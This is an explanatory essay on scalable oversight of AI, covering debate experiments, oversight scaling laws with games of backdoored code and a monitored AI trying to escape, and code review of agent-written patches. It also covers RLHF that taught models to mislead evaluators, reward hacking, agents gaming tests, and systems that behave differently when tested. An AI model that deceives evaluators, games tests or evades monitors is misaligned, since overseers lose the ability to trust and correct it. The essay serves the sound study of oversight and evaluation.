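The early experiments mostly tested judges that had less information than the debaters but were not necessarily less capable, which is an easier case than the one the theory addresses. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When two AI systems that could see the whole image competed to choose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

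Later studies tested debate on reading comprehension, with debaters who had read a long passage and a judge who had not. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate helped in this setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from debaters finding the relevant evidence for the judge, not from better judgment. Assigning a consultant to defend an answer it thinks is wrong may also have made the baseline artificially weak.

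Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

### Judges who are less able

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, all with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline had no critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

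| Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in score from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted. Further rounds of argument after a single critique brought no measurable improvement.

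Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. They recommend testing for both before relying on debate. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. Testing the first condition also requires problems with known answers, but people want debate mainly for questions without them.

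Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had once been an established market. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, without access to any hidden text.

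Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no clear change. However, the judges who read debates started below chance and ended only modestly above it. With roughly 100 people in each of the five conditions, the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be random. Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy. Judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

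Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left the stronger ones little room to improve.

### Using debate in training

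Those experiments tested debates between finished models, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model proposed solutions and criticized them, and a weaker model judged. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

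In the baseline, the model soon exploited the judge's mistakes. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

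These results depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that systems trained by debate will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. When they rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. At least in this case, refuting a lie was harder to learn than was hoped in the 2018 proposal. In another 2026 study of mathematics, Wells and colleagues found that the solutions became more accurate but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

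### When the gap grows

None of these studies shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They call the overseer the guard and the overseen system the Houdini. If their ratings in a particular game are G and H, the guard wins with probability

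p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the guard wins half the time, and if it is 400 points behind it wins one time in eleven.

They also give each model a general rating, which is its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope can differ between guards and Houdinis.

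They studied four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, the guard is the judge. In Backdoor Code, it inspects programs for hidden harmful behavior, and in Wargames it monitors a fictional AI system that is trying to escape. Their fitted lines predict the following success rates when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first guard's, using the best number of intermediate overseers:

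| Game | Oversight succeeds | How skill changes with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, guards faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level |

Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, although it appears far better than the rates for the other games. More encouragingly, stronger debaters did not become harder to judge, presumably because both sides improved together. In all four games, success generally declines as the gap grows.

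### Chains of overseers

One way to handle a large capability gap between an overseer and a model is to divide it into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

Suppose that skill at oversight rises point for point with general ability, and that a guard would be 400 points ahead of an equally capable Houdini. The target is 800 points more capable than the first guard. If this guard oversees the target directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is instead split into four steps of 200 points, each guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so all four steps succeed 33% of the time. A fifth step would slightly lower the overall success rate, because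 each added step can also fail.

A chain of guards, each overseeing a stronger system, helps only when the game favors the guard. If equally capable players are evenly matched, a guard directly overseeing a system 800 Elo points stronger succeeds about 1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two equal steps lowers the chance to 0.8%, because both steps must succeed. Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps grows with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, where Houdinis (the systems being overseen) improve faster than guards, two steps are best for a certain range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger gaps.

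The risk also grows as developers repeat the process. If each use of a chain has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 uses.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and that they told the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also tested each link separately, although in a real chain an error in one link could make later errors more likely. A chain requires each model to earn trust before it becomes an overseer, and a weaker model's win against it at Mafia would be a weak reason to trust it.

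## Software judged by tests and reviewers

In the Backdoor Code game, models looked for harmful behavior planted in a program. Programmers more often have to decide whether to accept AI-written code that may contain unintentional mistakes. AI agents can write code faster than people can read it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project in which one developer submitted as many agent-written changes in three days as in the previous three years without an agent. Epoch AI examined 7,524 accepted changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by AI models.

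A reviewer who receives that much code in a morning can't work through all of it. She usually starts with tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer.

### Three passing tests and a tie

Suppose an agent has to write a function for an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It delivers this:

```
def price(bids):
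    return sorted(set(bids))[-2]
```

The function removes duplicates from the list of bids, sorts the rest in ascending order, and returns the second-to-last number. For bids of 10, 30 and 20 it returns 20. For 5 and 8 it returns 5, and for 7, 1, 9 and 4 it returns 7. All three answers are right, because the winner should pay the second-highest bid. But if two people bid 30 and a third bids 20, the winner should pay 30, and the function returns 20 because it removed one of the 30s. If the only two bidders both bid 30, it crashes.

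Random tests could miss the bug. With three random bids between 1 and 1,000, the top two tie in only 0.15% of cases, so a thousand tests would miss it 22% of the time. Random testing of ordinary software offers no guarantee like that of Freivalds's test, because a program can be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of its inputs. Real bidders like round numbers, so ties would be far more common in use than in the tests.

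A test suite covers only part of the specification, so it is unsound as a check and can pass incorrect code. It can also be incomplete, rejecting correct code because it requires something the specification doesn't, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks taken from real projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests enforced details missing from the instructions, while others let incomplete solutions pass. AI investigators flagged the second problem in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers flagged it in 9.4%.

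Other researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks, and ran them on solutions that had passed the original tests. According to Shen and colleagues, the new tests rejected about one in five of the passing solutions from the 30 best agents.

### What maintainers reject

Code that behaves correctly may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early comparison on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of these got the main functionality wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26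 minutes each, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a whole task.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by five AI models for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR scored the models relative to this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

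After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had only poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. When the maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

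The study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models are much better.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is a newer measure of the same thing. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what they would require of a solution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution earns a weighted share of the points, or nothing if it fails any essential requirement, so these scores are not merge rates. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, deliberately chose hard tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models do everyday work.

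Besides correct behavior, maintainers want code that will keep working when someone changes it later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the first version of FrontierCode. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see exactly the same text, so no test of the output could detect the difference. The maintainer's objection is that if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there.

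Maintainers also merge flawed code. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition often found overlooked edge cases when it audited the merged code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

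Many of these patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch had done anything. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's tests on the unrepaired program, where they have to fail. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks or none at all. A test without explicit checks passes unless the code crashes. An agent that knows how its work will be graded may also try to pass the tests instead of doing the task, which makes a passing result even weaker evidence.

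In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. They relied less on test coverage and more on reasoning through critical cases themselves. A careful reader would find the tie in the auction this way, but reviewers are short of the time it takes.

### Training on approval

Human judgment has a further weakness when developers use it to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, the model can get higher predicted ratings by producing wrong answers of that kind.

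Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. A pilot study had shown that such evaluators write only two or three simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

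Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

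In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

The rates that Wen and colleagues measured are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the experimental code, which they think made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). After correcting one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80% and also made misleading language more common.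 Kenton and colleagues saw rewards rise while accuracy fell when a weaker AI model was the judge. The general danger is therefore better supported than the specific rates.

### Critics that find faults and invent them

One remedy is to give the evaluator a critic, an AI model that points out possible faults. She then only has to confirm a bug that the critic describes instead of finding one herself. For the auction function, the critique "try 30, 30 and 20" takes seconds to check.

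McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code written by ChatGPT. To create examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then compared critiques of the same code, and training rewarded the critic for writing the kind they rated highly. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

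The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how often this happened by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the predicted rating, h is the number of passages the critique complains about, and λ is a constant. Suppose one critique has a rating of 2.0 and makes one complaint, and another has a rating of 1.4 and makes three. With λ = 0.1 the first wins by 2.1 to 1.7, but with λ = 0.5 the second wins by 2.9 to 2.5. A higher λ therefore favors longer lists, which contain more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

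Shen and colleagues measured the same trade-off in November 2026 with much stronger models. They collected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

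| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the low false-alarm rate here leads to many mistaken rejections, because most incoming patches are correct. If about 167 in 1,000 patches (a sixth) are wrong, Opus at high effort would reject 91 of those along with 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistaken. The other 76 wrong patches would be accepted. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83% to 91%, at a cost of about 12 cents per review.

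The reviewers may have been better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked, though a model made that judgment too. This uncertainty shows that even after the fact, it was hard to say what the programs were supposed to do. Two of the three authors also work for a company that makes an automatic review tool.

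### Training a model to be checkable

Instead of helping the evaluator find faults, developers can train the model to write solutions in which faults are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated how likely each was to be correct. They trained the two in alternating rounds:

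1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover plays one of two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the process repeats.

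A helpful prover can't rely on stylistic tricks for long, because the sneaky prover would use the same tricks and the verifier would learn to ignore them. The helpful prover should therefore come to rely on features that wrong solutions can't easily copy, such as steps that a weak reader can follow and check. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though no human had taken part in the training.

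The method improved accuracy only about half as much as training a model solely to get the right answer, but its solutions were easier for people to judge. Unlike the fixed program that Amit and colleagues used, Kirchner's verifier was a trained model, so it might still accept a new kind of wrong solution. The method also produces a sneaky prover, and people became worse at spotting its mistakes as training went on. Finally, the method requires known answers, which are easy to get for school mathematics but rare for large pieces of software.

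### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If three reviewers each miss half of all wrong patches and their errors are independent, one wrong patch in eight gets past all three. If they all miss the same patches, half still get through, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Different AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, randomly chosen wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models shared many even when different companies had built them.

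Some of Shen and colleagues' results fit this, though they did not set out to test it. They left three patches out of the main sample by mistake and had the models review them later. Two of the patches were wrong, and all three models accepted both at every level of effort. When Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict. Asking the same model again therefore does not replace the fresh random questions of an interactive proof.

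Shared training data is one likely cause. Given only a problem's description, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the new lines in the official solutions, so it had probably seen many of them in training. When its review relied on a memorized solution, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder patches might explain part of the difference, but an author and a reviewer that have memorized the same solution could easily overlook the same gap in it.

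### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification relies on proof rather than on sample inputs or reviewers' opinions. Someone states in a formal language what the program must do, and another person or an AI system writes a proof that the program does it for every input. A proof checker such as Lean then checks each step of the proof.

A correct specification for the auction requires that, for any list of at least two bids, the price is one of the bids, at least two bids equal or exceed it, and at most one exceeds it. If the bids are 30, 30 and 20, the price must be 30, because two bids exceed 20. The agent's function therefore cannot be proved to meet the specification, and an evaluator who insists on a valid proof will never accept it, even if nobody thinks to test a tie.

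The main obstacle to formally verifying software used to be the labor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took some 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code. The researchers assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly, so users still had to trust those.

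AI systems are removing this obstacle. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean. A year later, Claude wrote both the con-leche kernel and its proof. An AI reviewer's approval is less reliable if the reviewer shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the program, but such a proof is equally good even if the model that wrote it shares them.

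The specification has no such protection. Suppose it defines the price as "the highest bid below the winning bid". This sounds like the rule of the auction, and the agent's function satisfies it whenever there are at least two different bids. A proof would pass every check, but the seller would still lose 10 if the bids were 30, 30 and 20. Asking an AI system to write the specification may not help, because a model that misread "second-highest" when it wrote the program could misread it the same way here. Somebody who knows how the auction works has to read the specification and check what it requires when two people bid the same amount.

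## Forecasts and protein designs tested against the world

An evaluator can check a hurricane forecast against the storm's actual path over the next five days, without understanding how the forecaster made the prediction. This is easier than seeing that an auction program handles ties wrongly, which requires knowing the auction's rules.

Testing forecasts against what happens is useful for AI models, whose reasoning people often can't follow. Traditional hurricane models solve the physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, said such models find patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own" (Michigan Public, 2025).

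### Measuring how far a forecast missed

Every six hours, the center issues an official forecast of where each storm will be up to 120 hours later. After the storm, the center's specialists work out the path it took. The track error is the distance along the Earth's surface between the predicted and actual positions. According to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center scores the original forecast even if it later issued a special update. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so a model gets no advantage from missing a difficult storm.

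Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (b − f) / b

Here f is the forecast's average error and b is the average error of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the typical behavior of past storms but not the present state of the atmosphere. For Atlantic forecasts three days ahead in 2025, the average error was 293.5 nautical miles for the baseline, 81.4 for the official forecasts and 66.5 for DeepMind's model. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometers.) The official forecasts therefore had a skill of 72%, and DeepMind's had 77%.

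| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official error | Atlantic: DeepMind error | Atlantic forecasts | Eastern Pacific: official error | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind error | Eastern Pacific forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
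| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

The average error of DeepMind's model was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 27% smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific, but slightly larger at five days in the Atlantic. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model wasn't available for them.

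The model predicted tracks better than the official forecasts did, but not wind speed. On wind speed, they were about equally good in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts had smaller errors at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. An evaluator would have been wrong to trust the model on wind speed because of its record on tracks.

DeepMind's model led again in 2026. Its track forecasts beat the official ones in both oceans through 6 September, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. It also did very well on Hurricane Isaias in October. But Lowry (2026) warns in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that AI hurricane models differ, so DeepMind's record is no reason to trust a competitor's model.

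The National Hurricane Center publishes its individual forecast errors back to 1970, so anyone can examine the official record. The "actual" path used to measure those errors involves some judgment, because analysts smooth out short wobbles, which can move the storm's center by five to ten miles. That hardly matters for an error of 100 miles, but it is a reason to ignore tiny differences between models at short range.

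### Acting before the storm arrives

The center issues warnings 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds or flooding, and residents have to decide whether to leave before anyone can measure the forecast's track error. Because they can't check that forecast in time, forecasters and residents have to rely on how accurate the model's earlier forecasts were.

According to the National Weather Service, the center and its partners tested AI models thoroughly before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began to use the models as guidance during the 2025 season, as they gained experience. A human forecaster still compares several models and decides on the official forecast. Some programs also combine models automatically. One of them, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its usual biases.

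Forecasters could often see the DeepMind model's prediction before making their own, so the official forecasts were not independent of it. The official forecasts still had larger track errors, which suggests that forecasters should have given the model more weight, although they could not have known this when the 2025 season began.

The center also uses its record to tell the public how uncertain a forecast is. Its maps show a cone around the predicted track, built from circles that would have contained two-thirds of the official errors over the previous five years. In 2026 the circle for an Atlantic storm had a radius of 95 nautical miles three days ahead and 200 five days ahead. If errors stay about the same size, the storm's center will be outside the circle a third of the time. Nobody can tell in advance which forecasts those will be, and a few will be very wrong. Cangialosi and colleagues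 found that these large errors pull the average error above the median.

### Designs that a laboratory can test first

An evaluator can test a new protein design before she has to rely on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body and blocking it, so designers look for small proteins that bind to a chosen target.

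In one common binding test, a laboratory makes the candidate protein, fixes the target to a surface and washes the candidate over it. Instruments measure how much stays attached after rinsing. A second surface without the target serves as a control to detect candidates that stick to everything, which are not useful.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding for designs against five human proteins. Onava, a partner company, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets (Faisal, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 2026).

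| Target | What it does | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | Promotes inflammation | 18 |
| VEGF-A | Makes blood vessels grow | 8 |
| PD-L1 | Helps tumors evade the immune system | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | Receives signals that keep immune cells alive | 3 |
| TrkA | Receives signals involved in pain | 1 |

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialized model picked the amino acids and two others chose which candidates to make. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole process. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. This comparison is much weaker than the hurricane center's because the two rates come from separate experiments.

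A success rate of 11% would be far too low for a hurricane forecast, but it is quite good for protein design because the laboratory can discard the 287 failed designs without harming anyone. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a batch of 26 has a 95% chance of containing at least one that binds, since 0.89²⁶ is about 0.05. TrkA is a harder target. If the designs were divided evenly among the targets, only about one in 64 of those for TrkA bound to it, and a batch would need about 190 designs for the same chance of success.

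The model also doesn't have to identify which of its designs are good, because a binding test works equally well on designs from a poor model. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted protein structures from amino acid sequences, it averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for a specialized predictor. Its predictions would be too inaccurate for a laboratory to rely on.

The test can be wrong. If it reported binding for 1% of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 successes would be false. The laboratory can easily deal with this by repeating the test on those 35 proteins.

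A more serious limit is that a protein can bind its target without being medically useful. As Faisal points out, OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind, what they do after binding or whether they are toxic. Answering those questions eventually requires trials in animals and people, which take years and can do harm, so a failed trial is far worse than a failed binding test.

### How much a clean record proves

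Suppose a system has answered n test questions without an error. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, an evaluator can set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/300, or 1%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would complete 300 trials without an error only 4.9% of the time.

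She needs three million trials without an error to bring the bound down to one in a million. The hurricane center issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans in 2025, and at that rate three million forecasts would take more than 5,500 years. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 4.7 million trials.

The bound applies to an error rate, so it is consistent with the objection that no finite number of answers can show that a halting box is always right. The bound also depends on three assumptions.

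One assumption is that the trials are independent. Hurricane forecasts aren't, because the center issues a new one every six hours for the same storm, and whatever caused a model's error in the morning will probably still affect its forecast in the evening. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison came from fewer than a dozen storms. Suppose 300 successful forecasts covered only 15 storms, and all the forecasts for a storm succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has 15 trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 18% instead of 1%. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports that the Atlantic had only ten named storms in 2026, and that only Isaias became a hurricane.

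New questions also have to resemble the old ones. A model that learned from past storms might do badly in unusual weather. The 2026 hurricane season partly tested this, because a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, suppressed storms in the Atlantic and fueled them in the Pacific (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). DeepMind's model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks, which is encouraging. But Google has upgraded the model since 2025, so some of its record comes from an older version.

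Finally, the system must not behave differently when someone is testing it. If an AI system can recognize tests and answers carefully only then, three million correct test answers would be no evidence about its other answers. Hurricane forecasts avoid this problem because the center scores the same forecasts that people use. An evaluator can do the same by checking a random sample of the answers a system gives in real use, as long as the system can't predict which ones she will pick. If she checks 300 and finds no errors, the 1% bound applies to all the answers from the period she sampled, including those she didn't check.

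### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives a storm a 70% chance of forming and it doesn't form, she may still have been right about the odds. But evaluators can check her forecasts as a group for calibration. She is well calibrated if storms form about 70% of the time when she says 70%, about 20% of the time when she says 20%, and so on.

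The hurricane center's staff estimate, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm or depression. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day forecasts, areas given a 10% to 30% chance developed more often than forecast.

Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose three forecasters assess the same ten disturbances, five of which become storms. Ann says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for five disturbances, four of which become storms, and 20% for the other five, one of which does. Cal divides them as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. One way to compare the forecasters is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the storm forms and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores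 are better.

| Forecaster | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.16 |
| Cal | No | 0.20 |

Ann is calibrated but can't tell one disturbance from another. Cal can tell them apart as well as Ben can, but loses points for claiming certainty.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability she really believes. If she believes the chance is q and says p, her expected score is

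q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast she reports, and the first is smallest when p = q. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. One uses the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 if she reports 70%, but 0.30 if she reports 100%. Training an AI system with this rule would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

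A well-calibrated system helps an evaluator decide where to spend her time. She might accept answers with a stated probability of 99% and examine the rest herself. About one in a hundred of the answers she accepts will still be wrong.

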